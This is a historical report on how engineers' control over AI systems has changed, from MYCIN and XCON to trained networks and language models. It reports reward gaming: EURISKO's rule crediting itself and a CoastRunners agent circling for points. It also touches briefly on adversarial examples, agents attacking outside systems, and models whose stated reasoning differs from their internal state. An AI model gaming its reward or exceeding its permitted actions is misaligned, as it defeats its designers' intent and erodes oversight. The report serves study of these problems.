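# How AI engineers' beliefs about controlling their systems have changed, from expert systems to language models

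## What control over an AI system means, and three ways of building one

The controllability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how far its developers can make it do what they intend. Since the 1970s, engineers have built AI systems in three main ways. They have written rules for a program to apply, trained neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training process adjusts), and trained language models (very large neural networks that continue text), which they steer with written instructions. Each method gives engineers a different kind of control, and their opinions about how strong that control is have changed along with the methods.

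The eras overlap. Work on MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics, began around 1972. Programs like it, which apply if-then rules taken from human experts, are called expert systems. They became an industry in the 1980s, with products such as XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* dates the peak of attendance at AI conferences to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, the method that still trains neural networks. Interest in expert systems then collapsed, but companies kept selling encoded rules in the 1990s as "business logic", and hospitals were still writing if-then rules in 2026. Commercial machines used neural networks to read cheques from 1996, but the networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Google researchers described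 the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* recounts. Agents, language models that act through software tools over many steps with little supervision, came into wide use after that.

### The parts of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even long discussions of "loss of control" rarely establish what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that applies to governments and schoolteachers as well as engineers. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability more narrowly, as the property that allows a person or other outside agent to intervene in a system's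 functioning. The system must make its state visible to the controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, likewise treat control as people's ability to reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a running system.

Control over an AI system can be divided into five parts. *Specification* means stating the desired behaviour in a form that engineers can build or train a system to follow. *Prediction* means knowing, before the system is used, what it will do on a new input. *Explanation* means giving the true reason the system produced an output, rather than a merely plausible one. *Correction* means changing one behaviour without unwanted changes to others. *Containment* means limiting what the system can affect and being able to stop it.

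Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind used a different division, sorting safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance in a post that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Their assurance category includes both looking inside a system and switching it off. In a history of engineers' beliefs, it is better to keep those two separate, because an engineer can often do one and not the other. A technician can cut the power to a machine that nobody understands, and ISO/IEC notes that the ability to intervene can matter for precisely those systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation or verifiable behaviour. A tester who has run a model on ten thousand past cases may forecast its error rate quite well without knowing why it fails on particular cases. A programmer who wrote every line of a system may still be unable to predict what the lines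 will do together.

### Rules written by hand

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the facts and the if-then rules, and the inference engine is the general-purpose program that applies them. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the fact A, an engine can work forwards to C. MYCIN mostly worked backwards. To find out about C, it looked for the rule that would establish C, then the rule that would establish B, and then asked the physician whether A was true.

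The rules came from interviews in which a "knowledge engineer" drew out a specialist's reasons for a decision and wrote each one down separately. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* records that the medical experts could examine and criticise rules in this form without difficulty.

Engineers could use any of the three methods to build a program that flags risky doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. Researchers at MIT wrote a dosing program for digitalis in the 1970s, and *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a 1981 paper by Swartout, reproduces some of its steps. If the level of calcium in the patient's blood is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets a reduction factor of 0.75. Otherwise the factor is 1.00. We can turn this into a checker by adding an invented rule that flags any order larger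 than the usual dose multiplied by the factor. If the usual dose is 100 units, a patient whose calcium is 11 has a limit of 75, so the program flags an order for 90. The engineer's intention is visible in the numbers 10 and 0.75.

Suppose the checker then passes an order for 90 units for a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency. The engineer prints the trace, a record of which rules ran and with what values, and finds that no rule mentions the thyroid. To fix this, the engineer adds a rule that multiplies the limit by 0.67, the factor the MIT program used for this condition. But some patients will have both myxedema and high calcium, and somebody must decide whether to multiply the two factors, for a limit of about 50 units, or apply only the lower one, for a limit of 67. Quite possibly nobody asked the cardiologist who supplied the two rules.

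The clash is easy to spot with two rules. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described the same difficulty in a working system that a newcomer had taken over from its original developer. The order in which such rules run depends on the data and emerges only at run time, so a maintainer who adds a rule has to ask what else it might affect. They proposed counting the connections between rules. One rule feeds another if its action creates, alters or deletes a fact that the other rule tests. Among *n* rules there are at most *n*² such connections, so the share of *n*² that exists measures how far a single edit could spread. If the share is 1, any rule could interfere with any other.

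Explanations could also be incomplete. The MIT program's trace accurately described what the program had done, because it came directly from the code. It could show a doctor that high calcium had led to a lower dose, but not that calcium matters because, like digitalis, it makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The programmer had needed that fact to write the rule, but the program could run without it. When Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program in the spring of 1979, they asked for reasons of this kind, among other things.

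### A network trained on examples

For the trained version the engineer collects past orders, each with some inputs (age, weight, calcium level, dose) and the wanted answer, say whether a pharmacist objected. The inputs pass through layers of connections. Each connection multiplies what it receives by a number, its weight, and at the far end comes a score between 0 and 1. A formula, the loss *L*, measures how far the score lies from the recorded answer. Back-propagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

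$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many such steps the scores fit the examples, and the engineer hopes that they will also fit patients who were not among them. Where nobody can supply right answers, a reward can take their place. The network tries actions, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Video games suited DeepMind's early work of this type because a game keeps its own score.

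Engineers now express what they want through their choice of examples and of the score used to tune the model. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, built a system to check orders for blood thinners at a South Korean hospital, partly from rules and partly from a trained model. The model is a collection of decision trees, not a neural network, but it also gets its behaviour from examples. They trained it on 75,200 orders from 2020, of which 812 had needed a pharmacist's intervention. The model therefore imitates the objections of one hospital's pharmacists in one year, which is close to identifying risky orders but not the same. Choosing the score also takes care. The team tuned the model mainly for accuracy, but errors were so rare that a model that never flagged anything would have been 98.9 per cent accurate.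 They did judge the finished system by other measures.

Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, relied even less on anyone stating what they wanted. Their models, one for each of 21 drugs, used only the age, weight and dose from a Japanese hospital's past prescriptions and picked out whatever was unusual. This works as long as the unusual prescriptions are the dangerous ones, but a mistake that doctors made routinely would look normal.

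When a trained checker passes a bad order, the engineer has no rule to look up. In systems trained on large bodies of data, the weights have no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge, according to Communications of the ACM. The Korean system uses both rules and a trained model, and an alert from the rules shows the pharmacist which rule the order broke, while an alert from the model gives a probability.

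Repairs differed in the same way. After a pilot run turned up faults such as outdated laboratory results and wrongly calculated treatment durations, Jeong and colleagues revised nine rules and added six. They also added 435 newly reviewed orders, nine of them errors, to the model's training data and retrained it. An engineer can explain what each of the fifteen rule changes was for, but retraining can change the model's score on any order. Engineers can find out where it has done so only by testing the model on new cases.

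Prediction became less reliable when the system moved to another hospital, partly because of its rules. At the hospital where the team developed it, pharmacists rated 86 per cent of 88 alerts useful. At the second hospital, the same finished system produced 310 alerts, and pharmacists rated 26 per cent of them useful.

### A language model with a prompt and tools

Developers start building a language model with the same weight-adjusting procedure, on a far larger scale. In this stage, called pretraining, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is always the next word or piece of a word. The resulting network continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions, so developers train it further. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language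 model to produce answers that this network scores highly. In later variants, an AI model makes some of the comparisons, often using written principles. Whoever builds a product with the model then directs it with a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and may connect it to tools such as a search engine or a hospital's records.

For the digitalis checker, the engineer writes no rules and collects no examples. The prompt might read: "Flag any digitalis dose that is too high for this patient, and give your reason." No earlier method let the engineer specify the task in words so close to what a hospital would say. But what counts as "too high" now depends on pretraining and feedback that other people carried out for other purposes. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Behind the Curtain*) that developers design specific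 behaviours far less than they do in traditional software. "You're sort of growing it," he said.

If the model approves a bad order, the engineer can ask why and will get a fluent explanation, but it may not be the true one. Google DeepMind's researchers, whom the same column quotes, build tools to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state." The MIT program's trace, by contrast, was a true record but left out the medical reasoning. A language model readily supplies medical reasoning, but that reasoning may have played no part in the output.

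To repair the system, the engineer can reword the prompt, attach reference texts, filter the output or pay for more training. None of these edits a rule about digitalis, because the model contains no such rule. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested reference texts on 91 prescribing errors in 40 written patient cases. Accuracy rose for every model except the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 51 to 49 per cent. A two-point drop on a test this small could be chance, and that model is far behind those of 2026. Still, even a repair as plausible as giving a dose checker the relevant reference texts brought no measurable improvement in the strongest model tested. Ong and colleagues suspect that one of the causes is that retrieved text sometimes conflicts with what the model absorbed in pretraining.

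Containment was hardly an issue for the rule-based checker, which could only print a flag. A language model with access to the prescribing system could cancel the order or change the dose, so someone has to decide which actions to permit and make sure the model stops when told to. Li and colleagues argue that training alone is not enough, because a model that has learned to prefer safe behaviour may still disobey an explicit command. Engineers had a practical reason to take this argument seriously after July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a test attacked an outside company's systems.

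### Whose beliefs, and how they show

This report is about the beliefs of practitioners, the people who design, train, maintain or do research on AI systems. MYCIN's builders already distinguished the engineers and the experts who helped them from the physicians who would later use the advice. The line between the groups is slightly blurred. A cardiologist who dictates rules helps design the system, as does a pharmacist who rewrites a language model's prompt. A doctor who only reads the system's flags is a user, and someone who only writes about AI is a commentator.

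What practitioners believe about control, what they say about it, and what their working habits imply can all differ. In October 1973 the MYCIN team told a funder that it would develop a program able to explain its knowledge and justify specific recommendations. That statement is good evidence of the team's aims but weaker evidence of its members' confidence, because grant applicants have reason to sound sure. Half a century later, the pressures on public statements are harder to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a preview of GPT-6 Astra that no one fully understands the consequences of AI's growing abilities, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The remark could be candour or advertising, and the release could reflect confidence or commercial pressure.

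Engineers' habits are less open to posturing than their answers to a questionnaire. A team that reruns all its old test cases after every small edit is acting as if edits have side effects, whatever its members say. But beliefs aren't the only cause of habits. A regulator may require the tests, and a team that skips them may be running late.

No survey has asked the same people the same questions from the expert-system years to the present, so the evidence for how engineers' beliefs have changed comes from case histories, experiments, surveys of different groups at different dates, and public statements. If engineers in 2026 sound less sure of their control than engineers did in 1984, some of them may have changed their minds. It is also possible that different people now do the work, or that engineers in 1984 would have had the same doubts about today's systems.

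## Rule-based expert systems: what their builders recorded

Engineers wrote the rules of expert systems by hand, but the people who built MYCIN and XCON, two of the best-known systems, found that this did not give them full control over the results. They could read any single rule and usually tell what it did. But their papers also describe experts who forgot to mention obvious conditions, and a set of rules that worked but kept getting harder to change.

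### MYCIN's explanations

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. The program asked a physician a question when one of its rules needed the answer. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, from the project's history, records that Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they devised a way to translate it. They also had a practical motive. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

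Doctors got most of the program's explanations through two commands, WHY and HOW. Suppose one rule identifies a bacterium as a streptococcus if it grows in chains, and another recommends penicillin for streptococcus. Working backwards from the treatment, the program prompts the doctor to say whether the bacteria grow in chains. If the doctor types WHY, the program prints the streptococcus rule, because that rule needs the answer. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up a level and prints the penicillin rule. HOW works in the other direction. If the doctor asks how the program concluded that the bacterium was a streptococcus, it prints the rule that led to that conclusion and the answers that satisfied the rule. Like the trace of MIT's digitalis program, these replies accurately recorded what the program had done.

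William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that by April he had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule stopped MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for children under seven. The program could print the rule but not the medical reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and can stain them for life.

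Clancey later worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules and patient cases to teach medical students. His team expected routine engineering. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) records that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanations could do for a student. Clancey found that the rules depended on three kinds of knowledge that they did not state. Support knowledge is the reason a rule holds, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structural knowledge is how the concepts are related, such as one disease being a type of another. Strategic knowledge is the plan for working through a case, which the rule writers had expressed partly through the order of a rule's conditions. For example, a rule might check whether the patient is an adult before it checks whether the patient drinks heavily. The age condition may have no medical significance. Perhaps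 the rule writer added it so that the program would not ask whether a young child drinks.

These gaps made the rules harder to correct as well as explain. Experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they know what it is for. A doctor might well give a six-year-old tetracycline if nothing else would save the child's life. An engineer who has only the rule has no basis for writing that exception, or for deciding whether the age limit should also apply to a new drug in the same family.

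Clancey's view of explanations kept changing. In 1993 he wrote that in the 1970s the researchers had thought of the justification for a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now saw it as a design rationale, written after the fact, that helps later engineers interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it correct. He was describing the earlier view from memory.

### R1 at Digital

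Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Staff called technical editors checked that the parts on each order would work together and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled them. After several attempts to automate this work with ordinary programs failed, Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. He built R1, which the company renamed XCON.

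In *R1* (1980), McDermott describes how he got the rules. He asked experts what to do in each subtask and pressed them for exceptions until they told him he had everything. When they saw the program's output, he wrote, they would "look at me strangely" and ask how R1 could have done that. The conditions missing from the rules usually seemed obvious once someone had explained them. McDermott suspected that people store this kind of knowledge in a way that makes the conditions hard to recall when they think only about the action. In April 1979 his prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he recalls guessing that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules.

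McDermott wrote in 1980 that one of the project's two main lessons was that refining and extending such a system is "quite easy". When an expert objected to a result, he found the rule responsible, copied it and added a condition to the copy. Harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask. In a shorter paper of the same year, also titled *R1*, he described each rule as "a more or less autonomous piece of knowledge".

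Predicting what the rules would do together was harder. To work out exactly how many rules could run just before or after a given rule, McDermott would have had to trace the effects of every possible order, which he called "more or less impossible". So Digital relied on testing. In the autumn of 1979 six experts checked R1's output for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all of which McDermott fixed. By April 1980 experts had examined more than 300 further orders and found only nine of the configurations unacceptable.

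R1 did less well in wider use. According to McDermott, between May and December 1980 staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data that people had entered, and confusion among the staff filing the reports. If so, the first three causes, which were faults in the program's own rules or data, affected roughly a quarter of all orders. Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long. McDermott attributed the shortfall to R1 having so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

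One complaint that year was that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. The plants assembled whatever they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use a diagram that included the added parts. McDermott wrote that the complaint "came as something of a shock". The rules did what he intended, but he had misunderstood what the plants needed. The remedy was to configure each incomplete order a second time without the additions, which took less than a month of one person's work.

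In 1981 McDermott still thought R1 was easy to extend. His evidence was that that remedy, and a feature for customers with special requirements, had been added with virtually no change to the existing rules. But he had also led a rewrite of the whole program, which reduced it to about 500 rules, and he warned that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to produce a "convoluted" rule base. He also worried that many of R1's supporters at Digital did not realise that it "will always make mistakes". They thought of it as a program that engineers could eventually free of bugs, while he thought of it as an expert that would continue to make occasional errors.

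### When several rules match

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4 and then OPS5, languages from Carnegie Mellon for writing programs as sets of rules. An OPS program keeps its facts in a shared store called working memory. On each cycle the engine finds every rule whose conditions match the facts, picks one and runs it. Running the rule changes the facts, so different rules may match on the next cycle. Picking the rule is called *conflict resolution*, and it mattered a good deal in R1, where several rules matched on almost every cycle.

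One way to choose between matching rules is by specificity. R1 had a general rule that installed a power supply if a module was in a cabinet and a supply was free. A unibus adaptor, one type of module, also needs a regulator, so R1 had a special rule for it that installed a supply and a regulator if both were free. When both rules matched, the engine picked the special rule, because that rule used every fact the general rule used and at least one more. McDermott could therefore add exceptions without changing the general rule.

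Engines can also pick by recency, preferring rules that match newly created facts, as the University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* explains. OPS5 programmers could not write their own selection method. Lindenmayer and colleagues, who maintained the rules for the Hubble telescope, could choose between two built-in methods, both of which relied on recency.

Here is an invented program in which a correct new rule spoils an unrelated result. The program puts circuit boards into numbered slots and starts with three rules:

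1. *Start*: if the program has finished checking the order, begin placing boards.
2. *Place*: if the program is placing boards and a board has no slot, put that board in the lowest free slot.
3. *Print*: if every board has a slot, print the diagram.

An order lists a printer board and then a disk board. The engine numbers facts as they arrive, so the printer board is fact 1 and the disk board is fact 2. When placing begins, *Place* matches both boards. The engine picks the newer fact first, so the disk board goes into slot 1 and the printer board into slot 2. This is the right layout because a fast disk controller normally belongs near the front.

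Then the shipping department wants labels, and an engineer adds another rule:

4. *Label*: if the program is checking the order and a printer board has no label, give it one.

*Label* is correct and doesn't involve slots. But OPS5 modifies a fact by deleting it and creating a replacement, so the printer board becomes fact 3. When placing begins, the engine now picks the printer board first and puts it in slot 1. The disk board goes into slot 2, and the diagram is wrong. A trace would show *Place* running twice, as its author wrote it. *Place* had worked only because orders happened to list the disk board last, and its author may never have noticed this.

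R1 avoided this problem because it worked out the best sequence of boards before placing any. McDermott wrote that for many other choices, it made no difference which of the matching rules ran. But adding a rule later can make the choice matter.

### Growth and RIME

In January 1981 Digital's own staff became responsible for developing the program. *R1 and Beyond*, Polit's account from Digital's side, says that most of the maintainers were engineers without expertise in AI and that none knew the OPS language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

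Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. They called XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming more and more difficult to change.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
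| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing | McDermott |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | After the rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all US assembly plants | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital able to maintain it | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configuring all US-made VAX-11 computers | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital writing a replacement | Soloway and colleagues |

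In principle, any two rules could interact. The 772 rules that R1 had in April 1980 made about 298,000 pairs, and 6,200 rules made about 19.2 million (6,200 × 6,199 ÷ 2). An eightfold increase in rules had increased the number of pairs about 65-fold.

The figure of 19.2 million pairs overstates the danger, because R1's rules were grouped into subtasks, with about eight rules in each, and a rule could run only while its subtask was active. If Digital had kept to groups of eight, only about 21,700 of the pairs would have been within the same group. But a subtask could leave behind facts that affected later subtasks. RuleWorks' *Knowledge Representation and Working Memory* explains that in OPS5 every rule could potentially match, change or delete items in the shared memory. A maintainer therefore had to look beyond the group to be sure that a change was safe.

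Digital's remedy was a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, explained that rules in large systems were hard to understand and modify because nobody had properly specified each rule's function. One rule might propose a next step and another might reject a bad one, yet both had the same if-then form. RIME gave engineers a set structure for stating what each rule did and when it should apply, so that less depended on the engine's choice among matching rules. In the circuit-board program, the equivalent fix would be to state in *Place* that faster boards go first.

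Bachant (1988) acknowledged in *RIME* that people at Digital understood XCON's task well enough to use the program, with its thousands of working rules, every day. But Bachant wrote that their understanding "appears incomplete" when they considered building a tool to collect XCON's knowledge automatically.

It is harder to tell whether RIME solved the problem. While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier maintenance could become. One of them, Bachant, had worked on RIME. Yen and colleagues called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare", but they were promoting their own language. Wright (1993) also thought R1's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid.

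Growth weakened some parts of control more than others. Containment was never much of a problem, because the program produced diagrams and lists, and people did the assembling. In 1980 a technical editor checked each diagram before the technicians received it. Engineers could still read a single rule and follow what it did, although they could not always tell what it was for. Correction suffered most, though McDermott had found it very easy with 772 rules. Engineers had relied on testing from the start to predict what the program would do, and when about 3,100 rules change in a year, old test results soon stop being reliable.

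### EURISKO

People had written all the rules in MYCIN and XCON. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, also created rules of its own. Each of its concepts had a numerical "worth" of up to 1,000 and a record of its creator, who at first was always listed as Lenat. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* quotes Lenat on how the program designed fleets for Traveller, a war game. Its changes to the designs were random at first, but patterns soon emerged, such as an advantage for smaller ships, and the program turned what it learned from each winning fleet into new rules of thumb.

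The creator record had a loophole. In an article on the online forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox describe a rule that inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful rules, which made the program use it more often. This is an early case of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not want. Lenat, who had written the scoring scheme himself, dealt with such problems by hand. He left the program running overnight, looked at the results in the morning and sometimes removed errors and unpromising rules.

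EURISKO's fleets won a Traveller tournament, and won again the following year after the organisers changed the rules. How much credit the program deserves is disputed. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* cites Lenat's own estimate that 60 per cent of the credit was his and 40 per cent EURISKO's, and argues that even this probably gives the program too much. The self-crediting rule is better evidence about control than the victories, because it defeated the purpose of the score without having to be clever. But the LessWrong article is a second-hand account and does not establish how surprised Lenat was.

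### Gaps in the builders' accounts

Most of what we know about MYCIN and XCON comes from people who worked on them. That makes their admissions of trouble fairly credible, since McDermott had nothing to gain by inventing a 40 per cent rate of problem reports. But insiders also decide what to count. When plant staff reported a fault, Digital's own R1 group judged whether it was real or the person reporting it was confused. McDermott acknowledged that those closest to the project were willing to "shut their eyes when R1 stumbled".

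Accounts of the handover also differ. McDermott wrote that the new maintainers took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5 and could then make appropriate changes to the rules. Polit gave a figure of about a year for the whole process of taking over maintenance. Both may be right, but someone who read only McDermott would think a new team could take over the rules quite easily.

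Successful systems are also more likely to get a written history. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), members of the company's team look back on a decade of work on systems that Digital had reason to be proud of. A company that abandoned an expert system after a year had little reason to publish the details. Surveys of many developers, such as one involving NASA and IBM, are a better guide to how common these troubles were. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so nobody found out how its rules would have held up under years of revision.

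Digital's engineers also could not measure how much of their difficulty with XCON came from using rules and how much came from rapid changes in the company's products. By Digital's estimate, 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, so any program that did the same job would have needed constant revision. The company had no ordinary program to compare with XCON because its attempts to write one had failed.

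## Trained networks before chatbots: surprises and their causes

Digital's engineers could read any of XCON's rules. Neural networks had no such rules, so the engineers who trained them judged a network mainly by its accuracy on a test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. Between the 1990s and 2019, they found several ways a system could score well and still do something they did not want.

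### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s researchers at Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including a neural network with about 600 weights. The researchers built the models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. Among the 30 per cent or so of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died.

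One of the eight methods was a program that learned if-then rules from the records. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced an odd rule, which rated pneumonia patients with a record of asthma as less likely to die. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This prompt treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

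Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home and 5 in 100 would die in intensive care, while 11 in 100 of all pneumonia patients die. If doctors always send asthmatics to intensive care, the records will contain only the lower death rate for asthmatics. A model that fits the records perfectly will rank asthmatics among the lowest-risk patients, and a hospital that relied on it would send them home, where 20 in 100 would die.

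The researchers had foreseen this type of error. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that their data covered only hospital patients, so any model built from it assumed that low-risk patients would do equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated much the same assumption in 1997 and included asthma among the 46 characteristics in their study, but they did not mention the asthma rule. The story of that rule comes from Caruana, who worked on the project and published it about two decades later.

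Nobody could inspect the network to see whether it had learned the same pattern, but the team was sure it had. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which adds up a weighted term for each patient characteristic. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an engineer could correct that by changing one weight.

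Their caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the old hospital records and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The rule learner had missed both patterns. They published this in 2015, a year before the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI.

The team's choice is often described as giving up accuracy for safety. The usual measure of accuracy here is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The second column of figures below comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005),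 which used a different set of records that included patients treated at home.

| Model | AUC for death, hospital patients only | AUC for death, severe complications or certain emergencies, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | not reported | 0.851 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Readable model of 2015 | 0.857 | not reported |

A readable model might have been nearly as accurate as the network. Caruana and colleagues quote the largest gap, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer cases, and its developers suspected that their method of choosing variables had made the final version worse. The rule learner came within 0.012 of the network, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with 686 test patients.

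The network also looked safe in the 2005 study. It would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3 per cent) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, of whom five (1.8 per cent) had a bad outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice could save the United States almost $1.5 billion a year. But at least 114 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the comparison assumes that they would have done as well at home. The researchers stated this assumption but could not check it with their test data.

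Caruana points out that the same model would be right for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The plan to change that care made the model dangerous.

### Adversarial examples

By 2013 neural networks had become the best programs for labelling photographs. That year Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. To find these altered images, which researchers call *adversarial examples*, they used much the same calculation that trains a network, but adjusted the pixels, rather than the weights, to make a wrong label more likely.

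This surprised people because the networks had done so well on photographs they had never processed. A network that correctly labelled new pictures of dogs seemed to have learned what dogs look like. Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could be confused by images "indistinguishable from the regular examples".

Test accuracy is an average over images collected in the same way as the training images. It is a good guide to accuracy on more images of that kind, but a poor guide to accuracy on images someone has deliberately searched for. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every ordinary image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly not rational, but there are rational numbers as close to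 it as you like.

Early explanations blamed the complicated, irregular way in which networks respond to their inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause was the opposite: networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a program gives an image the score

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where each *x* is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is a weight. If an attacker raises every *x* with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every *x* with a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by

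$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A small colour photograph has about 150,000 such values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.004, roughly the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. Ordinary noise in a photograph therefore does little harm, and testers who only collected more photographs were unlikely to run into the problem.

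Goodfellow and colleagues also used adversarial examples as extra training data, which reduced one network's errors on ordinary images of handwritten digits. But researchers kept arguing for years about what caused adversarial examples, and by 2017 some were publicly comparing machine learning to alchemy.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong behaviour

EURISKO's self-crediting rule had exploited a score that Lenat wrote himself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's existing score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

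The trained program steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI was using the game in an internal test of how well its programs could race, and anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that this one raced well.

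DeepMind (2020) later attributed this behavior to *reward shaping*, the practice of giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal so that it can learn before it first reaches the goal. Unless designers choose them carefully, these rewards can change which strategy is best. In CoastRunners the targets kept coming back, so circling earned more reward than finishing.

Clark and Amodei concluded that it is often "difficult or infeasible" to capture exactly what people want in a score. They suggested having programs learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of the programs' behaviour, and warned that these remedies might have faults of their own. Amodei had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that year.

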